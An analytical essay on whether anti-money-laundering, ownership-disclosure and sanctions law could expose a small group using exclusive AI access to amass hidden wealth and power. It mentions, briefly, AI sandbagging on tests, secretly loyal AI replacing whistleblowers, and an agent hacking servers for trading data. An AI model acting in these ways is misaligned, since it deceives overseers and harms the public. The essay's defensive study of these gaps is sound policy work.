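# Anti-money-laundering, ownership-disclosure and sanctions law as a check on hidden wealth made with AI

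## Why hidden wealth from AI raises a question for financial-crime law

Governments use financial-crime law to try to keep criminals and their money out of the ordinary economy. It requires banks and many other firms to identify their customers, report payments they cannot explain, and turn away people under sanctions. Lawmakers have built it up since the 1970s, mostly with drug traffickers, corrupt officials and terrorist groups in mind. Research on the risks of artificial intelligence suggests another concern, that a few people with private access to a powerful AI system could use it to make money, and use the money to gain influence, before anyone outside knows. Whether the existing rules would expose such people, or at least slow them down, depends on who must collect what information from whom, and who reads it.

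AI-derived wealth here means money or assets that someone has earned, won or taken mainly by using an AI system's abilities. It includes fees for work that an AI agent did, trading profits, and funds stolen from a hacked exchange. Some of these involve a crime and some do not, and that difference matters a good deal in law.

### Exclusive access, and where money comes into the argument

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, sets out the underlying concern that people could seize political power with the help of AI that outperforms top human experts at skills such as strategic planning, persuasion and hacking. The report gives reasons to expect that only a few people will control such systems, whereas rival groups could hold each other in check if everyone had them. Fewer companies may be able to stay at the frontier, because training costs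 keep rising, AI that does AI research could turn a small lead into a very large one, and governments may merge projects for security. Access may then narrow further inside the remaining companies. Managers will keep the most dangerous abilities from ordinary staff, a chief executive can demand an exemption, and once AI systems do the research, few human researchers will need the strongest model. The people at the top might also conceal what their systems can do. In April 2025 no rule required a company to publish the abilities of a model it used only internally, and a model secretly loyal to its owners could deliberately do badly on tests.

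The report has less about money, and much of that is in notes and illustrations. Forethought estimates that the world spends roughly $50 trillion a year on human labour, and argues that a project whose AI could do most of that work would attract trillions in revenue, or in investment well before the revenue arrived. In one hypothetical scenario, a company raises trillions, builds factories and general-purpose robots, and uses them to make weapons when the government tries to break it up. According to a note on antitrust law, a chief executive could obscure a company's economic power with subsidiaries, companies owned by allies, and misleading accounts.

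That note is the closest the argument comes to financial-crime law. The report's main proposals are rules for how AI systems behave, audits for hidden loyalties, better security and more oversight of AI projects. They do not include bank checks, ownership disclosure or measures against money laundering. A limited search found no published work linking concern about AI-enabled power grabs to money-laundering law, though some may exist.

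The trillions depend on future AI that can do nearly everything people do, but a more modest version of the premise is already plausible by late 2026. The leading labs hold unreleased models stronger than the ones they sell, and they restrict some of what they do release. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), for example, describes one underlying model under two names: Fable for all users, and Mythos for organisations that apply for access to its cybersecurity or biology abilities. AI agents also complete a growing share of paid work. The usual measure is the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, which represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page. An agent must finish each project by itself, to the standard a client would expect of a commissioned professional. The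 best agent managed 2.5% of the projects when the index launched in October 2025, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a best score of 15.8% by July 2026 (Import AI gives 16.1% for the same model). In November Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, about twice the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Anthropic figures reproduced in Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026).

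These projects would earn an operator less than the percentages suggest. They pay a little under $600 each on average, so making $100 million would take about 170,000 accepted jobs, and the operator would probably run out of clients first. Hinchcliffe cautions that the index covers a restricted sample of tasks and does not measure the share of jobs that AI could take over. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee. Fable is also on public sale, so anyone who makes money with it will soon have competitors. A large private fortune would more likely come from something the public models cannot yet do, perhaps in trading or hacking, so the argument depends heavily on exclusive access.

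### Why the owners would want secrecy, and why the money surfaces anyway

A group in this position has a practical reason to hide. *Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the pseudonymous author nonplus (2026), puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%, assuming that AI far beyond human ability arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Routes led by the head of an AI company account for only about 8 percentage points of that, mainly because the company's home government can notice its growing strength and step in. The author describes these numbers as gut estimates combined with a simple model, so the exact figures are not reliable. But if this protection depends on the government seeing a concentration of power in time, wealth that nobody can trace to its owners weakens the protection.

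Secrecy matters more on some routes than on others. Most of the risk in nonplus's estimate involves a head of government, who has public money to spend and often some authority over the agencies that enforce financial-crime law. Forethought mentions a company that outgrows the state, buying up most of a country's resources without violence and perhaps without breaking any law. Ownership disclosure adds little when everybody already knows the owner. If financial-crime law is useful against this danger, it is useful against people who are rich enough to pose a threat but still weak enough that discovery would stop them.

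AI may also reduce the number of people who know about a hidden fortune and could expose it. Managing a large fortune ordinarily involves traders, bookkeepers, lawyers and assistants, any of whom may talk. Forethought argues that human reluctance to carry out illegal orders has long been a check on power, and that loyal AI systems could replace the employees who might refuse or blow the whistle. The same would hold for a treasury department. That would leave people outside the group, such as the bank's compliance officer, the notary and the company that sells the chips. The law already requires some of them to ask questions.

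The group will have to deal with such people sooner or later, because it must spend its money to gain influence. Computing is expensive, and Forethought cites a forecast that the largest training run will cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027, with data centres costing hundreds of billions. A group that rents its computing still has to pay a supplier, usually from an account in a company's name. Most sellers of land, factories, lobbying services and company shares also want ordinary money paid through an ordinary bank. Cryptocurrency can delay these dealings, and avoid them for some purchases, but anyone who wants to own a power station will eventually have to sign the purchase documents.

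### Four bodies of law

The rules are similar in much of the world because the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. FATF publishes recommendations, examines how countries carry them out, and names those that fall short, but it cannot pass laws or prosecute anyone. Money laundering means dealing with the proceeds of crime, typically to hide their origin, ownership or control. The earlier crime is called the predicate offence, or "specified unlawful activity" in US law, and without one, hiding wealth is not money laundering. Several of the duties below also apply to money that does not come from crime.

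For most fortunes, the first check is the know-your-customer (KYC) check, in which a financial firm establishes who its customer is and what the account is for. If the customer is a company, its name may reveal very little, because it may be a shell company, which has no real operations and exists to hold assets or accounts. The firm therefore has to look for the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the company. In the United States, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, imposed this duty on banks and some other firms through its Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Rule of 2016. Banks ask these questions whether or not they suspect a crime, so the checks also apply to AI-derived fortunes made legally. However, the bank keeps the answers in its own files, and officials see them only if they ask or if the bank has a reason to report.

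Suspicion reporting is meant to supply that reason. A suspicious activity report (SAR) is a confidential report from a financial firm to the government about a transaction the firm suspects or cannot explain. In the United States, the report goes to FinCEN, and the firm may not tell the customer that it has filed one. The firm does not have to prove a crime or even know which crime might be involved. But it must notice something odd, and an investigator must then pick its report out of a great many others.

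An ownership register is a government database of companies' beneficial owners. A company in its scope has to report its owners to the government even if it never opens a bank account. Some countries let the public see the register, while others allow only officials and certain firms to see it. The US version dates from the Corporate Transparency Act (CTA) of 2021, which required companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN. The Treasury cut back that requirement in 2025 and 2026.

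The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), another part of the US Treasury, publishes a sanctions list of people, companies and other bodies with whom Americans may not deal. Firms check their customers and payments against the list, which is called sanctions screening. Other governments keep their own lists. Sanctions don't require a court conviction, so they are by far the quickest of these instruments once a government has decided to act. They are weak against hidden wealth because officials have to know whom to list, and a bank that screens a shell company finds nothing if it has the wrong owner on file.

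### Exposure, delay and denial

Friction here means anything in the law that exposes a fortune's owners, delays their use of it or denies them a service. A rule that achieves one of these effects well may do nothing to achieve the others.

Exposure happens when someone in a position to act learns who owns or controls the money. An owner is partly exposed when a bank has their true name on file, and more exposed when an investigator who understands what the money is for sees that name. Exposure alone doesn't stop anyone. Forethought points out that complex antitrust cases often take years and that a chief executive with money and political allies can prolong them further, so a government may know exactly who owns a fortune and still act too late.

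Delay is the time that a legal check adds before the owners can use their money. An ordinary launderer can usually wait out a three-month hold on an account, but a group that relies on a temporary lead in AI may not be able to. Forethought notes that less wealthy developers can often match frontier abilities one to two years later, so a delay of that length could outlast the advantage that produced the fortune. Fast progress can also work against the investigators. Davidson, cited in the same report, estimates a 40% chance that better software alone would bring three years' worth of progress at recent rates in the first four months after AI completely takes over AI research. In that case, the group would have moved on to something else long before an eighteen-month inquiry ended.

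Denial means that a firm or a government refuses the owners a service or blocks their assets. For example, a bank may close their account, an exchange may refuse to pay out, or a government may freeze a building under a sanctions order. Denial can happen without exposure, as when a bank turns down a company because it cannot establish who owns it. The owners then stay anonymous and can try a less careful bank the next day. How much a denial hurts them depends on how many other firms would take their money.

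## When money made with AI counts as criminal proceeds

An investigator who finds a large fortune in a shell company's name must first work out whether the money came from a crime. If it did, prosecutors can charge anyone who knowingly hides it or spends much of it, and a court can confiscate it. Otherwise, the owners have laundered nothing, and officials have far less reason to look at them. Wealth made with AI can be of either kind, and bank records alone may not show which, because a firm with an excellent trading model and a firm that trades on stolen data would both have large profits and few staff.

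### The two US offences

The main US money-laundering offence is in section 1956 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, and its basic form has four elements. The accused must have carried out or attempted a financial transaction. The money must in fact be the proceeds of "specified unlawful activity", the US term for predicate offences. The accused must have known that it came from some kind of felony. They must also have either meant to promote further predicate offences or evade tax, or known that the transaction would help someone avoid a reporting requirement or conceal the money's source, location, ownership or control. The maximum sentence is twenty years in prison and a fine of $500,000 or twice the value of the property, whichever is greater.

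Specified unlawful activity is a fixed list of crimes. It names dozens of federal crimes and includes almost all of the separate list in the racketeering statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Money Laundering* (2026) puts the total at several hundred, including state and foreign crimes. Proceeds are whatever a person derives, obtains or keeps through such a crime, directly or indirectly, before expenses. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Santos* (2008) that the word often meant only profits, and Congress responded in 2009 by adding gross receipts to the definition. The difference between receipts and profits could be large for crimes committed with AI, which is expensive to run. A group that spends $8 million on computing in order to steal $10 million has $10 million in criminal proceeds, though its profit is only $2 million.

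Knowledge is easier for the prosecution to prove. The accused need not know which felony produced the money, and deliberately avoiding finding out is no defence. AI agents could still complicate a case. Suppose an agent that trades for its owners breaks into a company's servers to read the quarterly results early, and the owners see only the profits. If they honestly believe the money is clean, they are not laundering it. There may also be no predicate offence, since computer fraud requires intent and nobody can charge the agent. It is unclear how courts would treat such a case, though owners who had reason to suspect the break-in would be in a much weaker position.

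Concealment must be a purpose of the transaction. In *Cuellar v. United States* (2008), the Supreme Court held that smuggling hidden cash out of the country was not enough without evidence of a plan to disguise whose money it was, where it came from or where it would end up. According to the Congressional Research Service, courts look for signs such as unusual secrecy, third parties who stand in for the real owner, and illegal profits in a legitimate business's account. If a group put stolen money into shell companies to hide who owned it, its use of those companies would therefore be much of the evidence against it.

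The companion offence, section 1957 (*Engaging in monetary transactions in property derived from specified unlawful activity*), does not require prosecutors to prove concealment. A person commits it by knowingly depositing, withdrawing or transferring more than $10,000 of criminal proceeds through a financial institution, a term that here includes car dealers, jewellers and casinos. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison. The group could hardly use its fortune to buy influence, whether by paying for computing, land or lobbyists, without crossing the $10,000 threshold.

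Confiscation may matter more than prison when nobody knows who the owners are. The government can seek the proceeds of a predicate offence without proving that anyone laundered them, and it can bring the case against the property itself. The owners must then come forward to claim the property or lose it by default. Investigators can force this choice without knowing who the owners are, as long as they can prove the crime.

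### Sorting AI-derived wealth by origin

It is ordinarily lawful to sell AI work, or to trade on public information with a better model than anyone else has, even if the model is kept secret. The greater risk for such a group is in what it says to get paid. Wire fraud, which is on the list of predicates, means using electronic communications in a scheme to cheat someone out of money or property. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held that a person who wins a contract with a material lie can be guilty of wire fraud even without intending to cause the other side a financial loss. If an operator used invented names to take freelance jobs from clients who insisted on human work, the otherwise lawful fees might therefore be criminal proceeds.

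The closest recent cases involve trading on someone else's information. In May 2026 prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer living in Switzerland, with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. He allegedly used an internal Google data tool to place bets on Polymarket, a market where people trade on the outcome of events. According to the Justice Department's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, he risked about $2.75 million in seven weeks and made about $1.2 million. The laundering charge closely follows the wording of section 1956. The complaint, as quoted in Axios' *Google engineer charged in $1.2M Polymarket case* (2026), accuses him of "attempting to obscure the source and ownership of his unlawful proceeds". The futures regulator sued him the same day (Sidley, 2026).

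A month earlier, prosecutors had charged a US soldier, Gannon Ken Van Dyke, over bets on the timing of the military operation to capture Nicolás Maduro. The Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit From Prediction Market Bets* puts his alleged gains at more than $400,000 and lists a count of making an unlawful monetary transaction, the section 1957 offence. Neither case depends on AI, but an employee of an AI company who traded on unpublished information about a coming model, or had a model do the trading, could face much the same charges.

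Such charges fail if the charge for the underlying crime fails. Wire fraud is on the list of qualifying crimes but commodities fraud is not named there, so the laundering counts in both cases probably depend on wire fraud, which requires a scheme to obtain someone else's money or property. Confidential information does not always count as property. In July 2025 an appeals court threw out the wire-fraud and laundering convictions of Nathaniel Chastain, a former executive of the digital-art marketplace OpenSea who had traded on confidential company information. Mayer Brown's *Second Circuit Vacates NFT “Insider Trading” Conviction in United States v. Chastain* (2025) explains that the trial judge had let the jury convict even if the information had no commercial value to the company. Van Dyke's lawyers now argue that government secrets are not property under the wire-fraud law, Stars and Stripes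 (2026) reports. Spagnuolo's lawyers moved to dismiss his case in September, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

This defence would be less useful to someone who stole an AI model. A company's unreleased model plainly has commercial value, and the racketeering list in the U.S. Code includes economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets. Connecting the theft to the money would be harder. Proceeds include property derived indirectly, which helps the prosecution. But if a stolen training method improves a model that then earns fees from thousands of customers, a defendant could argue that most of the income came from something else.

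Using an employer's model without permission is less clear-cut. Computer fraud is a predicate, but in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) the Supreme Court held that people entitled to use a system do not commit that crime merely by using it for a bad purpose. A researcher who breaks into a restricted model commits computer fraud, but one who runs a permitted model overnight for private trading probably does not. Prosecutors might instead try charging wire fraud over the value of the computing time. The chief executive may have the authority to approve the private use, in which case it is hard to identify a victim or a loss unless the executive lied to the board or investors. Computer-fraud law is poorly suited to the people Forethought was concerned about, the few at the top who can exempt themselves from the company's rules, because they already have access.

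Money from hacking or outright fraud most clearly counts as criminal proceeds. These crimes also tend to have a victim who notices the loss and reports it, which gives investigators a place to start.

| Origin of the money | Most likely predicate offence | Criminal proceeds in US law? |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful sales of AI work, or trading on public information | None | No, even if the owners hide it |
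| AI work sold by means of a material lie to the client | Wire fraud | Possibly |
| Trading on stolen or misused information | Wire fraud, securities fraud | Usually, if the information counts as the victim's property |
| Private use of an employer's model or computers | Computer fraud, wire fraud | Probably, if the user broke into a closed system; doubtful, if the user already had access |
| Use of a stolen model or training method | Trade-secret theft, economic espionage | Yes, as far as prosecutors can trace the income to the theft |
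| Hacking, theft from an exchange, investment fraud | Computer fraud, wire fraud | Yes |
| A bank loan obtained by lying about the borrower's owner | False statements to a bank, bank fraud | Yes, the loan itself |

### Why hiding lawful wealth is not laundering

Hiding lawfully earned wealth is not money laundering, however large the fortune or elaborate the secrecy. Section 1956 covers concealment of criminal proceeds, and without a predicate offence there are none. An investigator may therefore have excellent evidence of concealment, such as nominee directors and a dozen shell companies, but no laundering case. This is the central limit on using laundering offences against an AI fortune. It matters most when a group honestly makes a fortune with a model nobody else has and intends to use it to gain power, which is the situation these laws were least designed for.

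The clearest exception depends on how the group uses the money. Under section 1956, sending funds into or out of the United States with the intent to promote a predicate offence is a form of laundering, and the Congressional Research Service confirms that the funds need not come from any crime. A group that wires honest trading profits abroad to bribe a foreign official therefore commits this offence. The predicates also include felony breaches of the law on registering as a foreign agent, along with breaches of sanctions and of some export controls. A group seeking influence or advanced chips might commit such offences while spending a fortune it had earned legally. Prosecutors would have to prove the intent, though, and a transfer within one country does not count, since the domestic version of the promotion offence requires criminal proceeds.

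Lawful money can also become criminal proceeds when its owners keep it by committing a crime. The definition covers property that a person "retained" through an offence, and the Congressional Research Service takes this to include money from a lawful source. Hiding assets in a bankruptcy is one of the listed offences, but income-tax evasion is not. Section 1956 mentions tax evasion only as a possible purpose of moving dirty money, so failing to declare a lawfully earned AI fortune is a crime but does not by itself create a US laundering case.

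Many large fortunes would mix lawful and criminal money. If a group holds $90 million from lawful trading and $10 million from a hack in the same accounts, the section 1956 offence can cover a whole set of linked transactions under a single plan, as long as one of them involves the stolen money. Under section 1957, the appeals courts disagree about whether prosecutors must trace criminal proceeds to a particular purchase. Confiscation can also reach lawful money that the launderers blended with the proceeds as part of the laundering. One proven hack could therefore put much more than the stolen money at risk, which gives investigators a reason to pursue even a small crime inside a large fortune.

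### British and European definitions

The UK has no list of predicate offences. Under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, "criminal property" is a person's benefit from any criminal conduct, if the accused knows or suspects that it is one. Suspicion is a much lower standard than the knowledge that US prosecutors must prove. Tax evasion is criminal conduct too, so someone who hides a lawful AI fortune from the tax authority may hold criminal property, at least to the extent of the unpaid tax.

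British prosecutors may not have to identify the crime either. The Court of Appeal held in *R v Anwoir* (2008) that they can rely on how the accused handled the property, if it leaves no reasonable explanation except crime. This works well against an unemployed courier with a suitcase of cash, but would probably work less well against the owners of a powerful AI system, who could offer an innocent explanation for sudden wealth and might be able to prove it in court.

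A 2018 EU directive sets minimum rules for all member states except Denmark and Ireland. It defines criminal activity, broadly, as any offence with a maximum sentence of more than a year, plus listed categories that include fraud, insider dealing, cybercrime and tax crimes. The accused must have known that the property came from criminal activity, though states may extend the offence to people who suspected it or ought to have known. Prosecutors need not prove every fact of the original crime. Both UK and EU law still require an underlying crime, so a fortune that is honestly earned and fully taxed does not count as criminal proceeds under either.

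### Duties that apply to clean money

Some duties, including KYC checks and suspicion reports, apply wherever the money came from. A suspicion report can concern any transaction with no apparent lawful purpose. Owners of a lawful fortune can't expect a bank account if they refuse to answer the bank's questions, and a false answer may itself be a crime. If they borrow against their assets and name a false owner on the loan application, they commit a predicate offence, and the loan becomes criminal proceeds even though the assets behind it are lawful. A lie told only to open a deposit account fits that offence less easily.

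Separate rules apply to cash. Banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 and check the identity of anyone who buys a bank cheque with $3,000 or more in cash. Splitting transactions to avoid the reports is called structuring, and it is a crime under section 5324 of title 31 of the U.S. Code, *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*. The maximum prison sentence is usually five years, or ten if the structuring accompanies another offence or is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year. A person can be guilty even if the money was earned legally and, since 1994, even if they didn't know structuring was illegal. The Supreme Court ruled that year that prosecutors had to prove such knowledge, but Congress removed the requirement within months, according to the Justice Department's *Structuring*.

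Dennis Hastert, a former Speaker of the US House of Representatives, has the best-known conviction for structuring lawful money. In 2010 he agreed to pay $3.5 million to a person he had wronged decades earlier, partly to keep the matter secret. The Justice Department's *Plea Agreement* records that he then made fifteen cash withdrawals of $50,000 over nearly two years. Bank staff questioned him about them in about April 2012, and from July he took out less than $10,000 at a time. By December 2014 he had withdrawn another $952,000 from four banks in at least 106 visits. That month he told FBI agents that he was keeping the cash in a safe place.

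Hastert's original withdrawals were legal, and he pleaded guilty only to making the later ones smaller to avoid the reports. Prosecutors accepted that the money was clean and agreed to a reduced offence level, which the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2010 Federal Sentencing Guidelines Manual* (2010) limits to "the proceeds of lawful activity" intended for a lawful purpose. That level implied a sentence of no more than six months. The judge imposed fifteen months and a $250,000 fine in a case that centred on accusations that Hastert had sexually abused at least four students, as WILL's *Hastert Sentenced To 15 Months In Prison* (2016) reports. His sentence is therefore a poor guide to the penalty for structuring alone.

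The case shows that a duty to report can expose a secret to investigators even when the money has no criminal source. But the FBI interviewed Hastert about two years and eight months after the bank questioned him, and by then he had paid out roughly half of what he had promised. A group with a one-year lead in AI could have finished what it set out to do in that time.

Prosecutors seldom obtain convictions for structuring. TRAC, a research organisation that compiles federal court and enforcement records, counted four under section 5324 for fiscal 2026, compared with 308 under section 1956 by March of that year. Hastert came to the bank's attention because he needed banknotes, but fees for online work, trading profits and payments for computing all move electronically, so a fortune made with AI can easily fall outside the cash rules altogether.

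## What banks and investment firms must ask when an account is opened

In the United States, most firms that offer accounts to companies must find out something about the people behind those companies. The number of owners a bank would learn about depends mainly on how they have divided the company.

### Opening a company account

Suppose five colleagues with private access to an unreleased AI model set up a US company that uses it to trade, and one of them applies for a bank account. The bank must first identify the company. It collects the company's name, address and taxpayer number, and confirms that the company exists, usually from its incorporation papers or a public database. Most US states do not require owners' names on those papers, so at this point the bank knows little about the five colleagues.

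Staff then ask what the company does and how it expects to use the account. The Federal Register's *Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* (2016), the official notice that introduced the CDD Rule, calls the result a customer risk profile. The bank later uses this profile as a baseline for judging whether activity is suspicious. A consulting firm that expected $50,000 a month would stand out if it received $4 million, but a trading firm that truthfully predicted large, irregular sums would not. The bank might never learn about the AI model unless someone asked how a company with almost no staff makes so much money.

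The applicant must also name the company's beneficial owners. The eCFR's current *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers* lets the applicant use a standard form or supply the same information another way, provided they certify that it is accurate to the best of their knowledge. The bank then verifies each named person's identity, and a photocopy of a passport or driving licence can be enough. But it may take the customer's word for who the owners are, unless it knows of facts that reasonably cast doubt on the answer. The bank can therefore confirm that a named owner is a real person without checking that this person owns anything. A false answer could get past the bank, but investigators would still have a certified statement and someone to question.

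Many banks also give each customer a risk rating and use it to decide how closely to watch the account. The 2016 notice allows such ratings but does not require them. Typical warning signs include heavy use of cash, links to high-risk countries and owners who hold political office. These signs reflect the drug and corruption cases lawmakers had in mind. A US software company with American owners and no cash business would probably get a low rating, even if it controlled an AI system that nobody else had.

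That rating may soon matter more. In April 2026 FinCEN proposed anti-money-laundering rules that would have firms direct more attention to higher-risk customers than to lower-risk ones, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements*. A FinCEN fact sheet (2026) adds that supervisors and enforcement staff would focus more on significant or systematic failures by banks and less on technical compliance. These changes are a reasonable way to use limited staff against known kinds of crime, but they would do little to uncover a danger that the ratings don't measure.

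A stricter federal rule applies to private-banking accounts held for people who are not "US persons", broadly citizens and residents. These accounts require a deposit of at least $1 million and have a bank officer assigned to the client. The bank must identify everyone who can in practice direct the account through their control over the funds or their right to them, however small their shareholding. It must also establish where the money came from, what the account is for, and whether any owner is a senior foreign political figure. If one is, the bank must look specifically for the proceeds of corruption. Five foreign owners who ran an account together would probably all have to give their names. A private bank may well ask five Americans the same questions, but this rule does not require it to.

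### The two ownership tests

For an ordinary company account, the CDD Rule defines a beneficial owner by two tests, and the bank must apply both:

- **The equity test** covers each individual who owns 25% or more of the company's equity, directly or indirectly, "through any contract, arrangement, understanding, relationship or otherwise".
- **The control test** covers one individual with significant responsibility to control, manage or direct the company, such as a chief executive, a general partner or anyone else who regularly does similar work.

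At most four people can meet the equity test, because five holdings of 25% would exceed 100% of the company. If no individual reaches 25%, the bank need not identify anyone under this test, according to the FFIEC examiners' manual, *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*. The bank must also identify one person under the control test, so the total is between one and five people for each company.

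In the example, the five colleagues own 20% each. That is below 25%, so none of them is listed under the equity test. One person is listed under the control test, who could be one of the five or a hired chief executive who owns no shares. If it is the chief executive, the bank can follow the rule exactly, and the company can answer truthfully, without listing any of the five as a beneficial owner. The certification also shows who opened the account, so the colleague who applied would appear on it in that role. If the hired chief executive had applied instead, none of the five would appear on it.

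| Who owns the equity | People the equity test names | People the control test names |
|---|---|---|
| One person with 100% | That person | One manager, possibly the same person |
| Four people with 25% each | All four | One manager, possibly one of the four |
| Five people with 20% each | Nobody | One manager, possibly one of the five |
| A trust with 60%, four people with 10% each | The trustee | One manager |

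Indirect holdings and informal arrangements count as well. A person who owns half of a parent company that owns half of the customer has 25%, and the customer must name them. If three of the five shareholders were holding their shares for a sixth person, that person would have 60%, and the certification would be false if it left them out. The rule requires less disclosure for trusts, because it treats the trustee as the owner. The trustee may be a lawyer or a trust company, so the bank can satisfy the rule without learning who benefits from the trust.

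Other laws use different tests. The Corporate Transparency Act defined control more broadly and did not limit it to one person, and US sanctions apply to companies in which sanctioned people together own 50% or more.

### What a careful bank may still ask

The two tests set a minimum. The CDD Rule allows a bank to identify additional people if it thinks the risk justifies it, and FinCEN guidance reproduced on regalert.today confirms that firms may adopt stricter policies than the rule requires. Amegy Bank, for example, tells business customers on its *Beneficial Ownership* page that in certain situations it may want details of owners who hold less than 25%.

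If the certification lists no equity owner, a careful bank could ask for the complete list of shareholders. It could also ask who supplied the company's starting capital, who shares in the profits, and who can give instructions on the account (including whether software does so). If the company makes its money from AI, it would also be worth asking who controls the model, because the company may own very little, and the people who decide how the model is used and could move it to another company may not be shareholders. The CDD Rule does not require banks to ask who controls the model, and a bank has little reason to think of it unless its staff have heard of the concern.

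Commercial pressure discourages banks from asking more than the law requires, because a new customer with large balances is valuable and competitors may ask only the legal minimum. But a bank can refuse to open the account until it gets an answer, and few investigators have that much influence so early on.

### The November 2026 proposal

On 17 November 2026, FinCEN proposed changes to the ownership part of the CDD Rule, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) describes three changes.

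On 13 February 2026, FinCEN issued an order that lifted a bank's duty to identify and verify the owners again each time an existing company customer opened another account. The proposal would write this relief into the regulation. A bank would still have to check the owners at the first account, according to the investor newsletter *FinCEN Just Moved to Kill a Form Banks File 5 Million Times* (Gayed, 2026). After that it would check again only if it learned facts that cast reasonable doubt on the old information, or if its own risk procedures called for an update.

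WilmerHale welcomes the change because collecting the same information repeatedly has little value. That is true while a company's owners stay the same, but owners can sell, and the old rule gave the bank an automatic occasion to notice. Under the proposal, a company could open its first account as a small software business, pass to new owners and grow very rich, without any fixed date on which the bank had to ask again. The bank would have to rely on its continuing monitoring to detect the change. A sudden jump in income should prompt a new review, but a sale of shares may leave no trace in the account.

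The proposal would also confirm that firms can ask for more information about beneficial owners. Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence, Codify Beneficial Ownership Relief* (2026), which relays the Treasury's summary, describes this broadly as information that may help reduce risk or address supervisors' concerns. WilmerHale makes clear that the main subject is immigration status and permission to work, in line with an executive order from President Trump. Banks can already ask about smaller shareholders, so the change would add little to their powers, though an explicit rule might make it easier for a compliance officer to press a reluctant customer.

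Under the third change, firms could no longer accept an individual taxpayer identification number in place of a Social Security number. The US tax authority issues taxpayer identification numbers to people who must file tax returns but cannot get a Social Security number. Gayed notes that foreign owners could still use a passport. The change would affect many immigrants who own businesses, but not AI company insiders who are US citizens.

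None of the three would change the 25% threshold or the control test's one-person limit. If FinCEN adopts the proposal as written, the five equal owners' position would stay the same.

The proposal also estimates how many accounts the rule affects. As Gayed reports, FinCEN counts 14,554 covered firms, of which 8,988 are banks, 3,277 securities brokers or dealers, 1,335 mutual funds and 954 futures firms. It assumes that each firm opens 1.5 company accounts per business day, 250 days a year, for a total of 5,457,750 a year, or nearly 22,000 every business day. This total is rough. FinCEN acknowledges that it has limited information to support the figure of 1.5 and that the true number may be higher, and a national bank almost certainly opens far more company accounts than a small futures broker. Still, the estimate suggests that a bank could spend little time on any one application that appears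 to be in order.

### Which firms and customers the rule covers

FinCEN counts four kinds of firm that must identify beneficial owners (Federal Register, 2016): banks; securities brokers or dealers; mutual funds; and futures commission merchants and introducing brokers (firms that handle or refer customers' futures trades). A group that trades shares or futures with an AI model would therefore face the same two tests at its broker as at its bank. Lawyers and the agents who set up companies are not on the list.

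The rule also exempts some customers. A bank need not identify the owners of companies listed on a US stock exchange or of most regulated financial firms, presumably because a regulator already holds information about them. Non-profit corporations have to name only a control person. Some narrow types of credit are exempt too, including equipment loans where the lender pays the seller directly. Such a loan could pay for servers, which might be among an AI group's largest purchases, but the exemption does not cover any account from which the company can pay others.

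Investment advisers, which manage money for funds and wealthy clients, are the most important firms the rules leave out. In 2024 FinCEN issued a rule that would cover many of them, after a Treasury assessment found that criminals and others could use advisers to enter the US financial system. The rule would require programmes with compliance officers, customer due diligence and suspicious activity reports, which Solowiejczyk and Dailey describe as bank-like in *FinCEN Delays Investment Adviser AML/CFT Rule to January 2028*.

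This rule is scheduled to take effect on 1 January 2028. FinCEN postponed it from 1 January 2026 in a final rule published on 2 January 2026, after announcing the same change in 2025 (FinCEN, 2025). As of December 2026, advisers therefore have no general duty under this rule to run an anti-money-laundering programme or to report suspicions. Randall (2026) mistakenly wrote in October, in *FinCEN rule "essentially dead" for U.S. firms, compliance experts warn*, that the rule took effect in January 2026.

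The rule may not take effect as written even in 2028, because FinCEN has said it will reconsider which advisers the rule covers. A separate rule on identifying advisers' customers is still a proposal, and FinCEN intends to revisit that too, according to the law firm Davis Polk. FinCEN said it delayed the rule to give advisers time to prepare and to fit the rule to their varied businesses. It estimated that the delay would save about $1.45 billion. Transparency organisations objected that advisers had already had almost two years to prepare and that corrupt officials and sanctioned people could exploit the gap, and FinCEN accepted that the risks remain.

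The delay affects several kinds of investment business differently:

- **Hedge funds.** Larger hedge funds usually have an adviser registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The CDD Rule excludes a fund with such an adviser altogether, so the fund's bank need not name its investors or its manager. The adviser will normally know who has invested, for tax and contractual reasons, but the rule that would make it apply bank-like checks to them has not started.
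- **Venture funds.** Their advisers can often avoid full registration and file shorter reports with the SEC as "exempt reporting advisers". A bank must identify one control person for a fund of this kind, but none of its investors. The delayed rule would cover these advisers from 2028.
- **Single-family offices.** These are private firms that manage one family's wealth. If an office serves only family clients, belongs to them and does not offer advice to the public, it falls outside the legal definition of an investment adviser. The delayed rule covers only registered and exempt reporting advisers, so it would not reach such an office even after 2028.

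The gap is narrower in practice than this list suggests. According to comments FinCEN received, many advisers, particularly those connected with a bank or broker, already carry out some of the checks. A family office still needs a bank and a broker, and both must apply the two ownership tests to any company the office uses. Unrelated colleagues could each have a single-family office, but they could not normally share one, because the exclusion depends on family ties.

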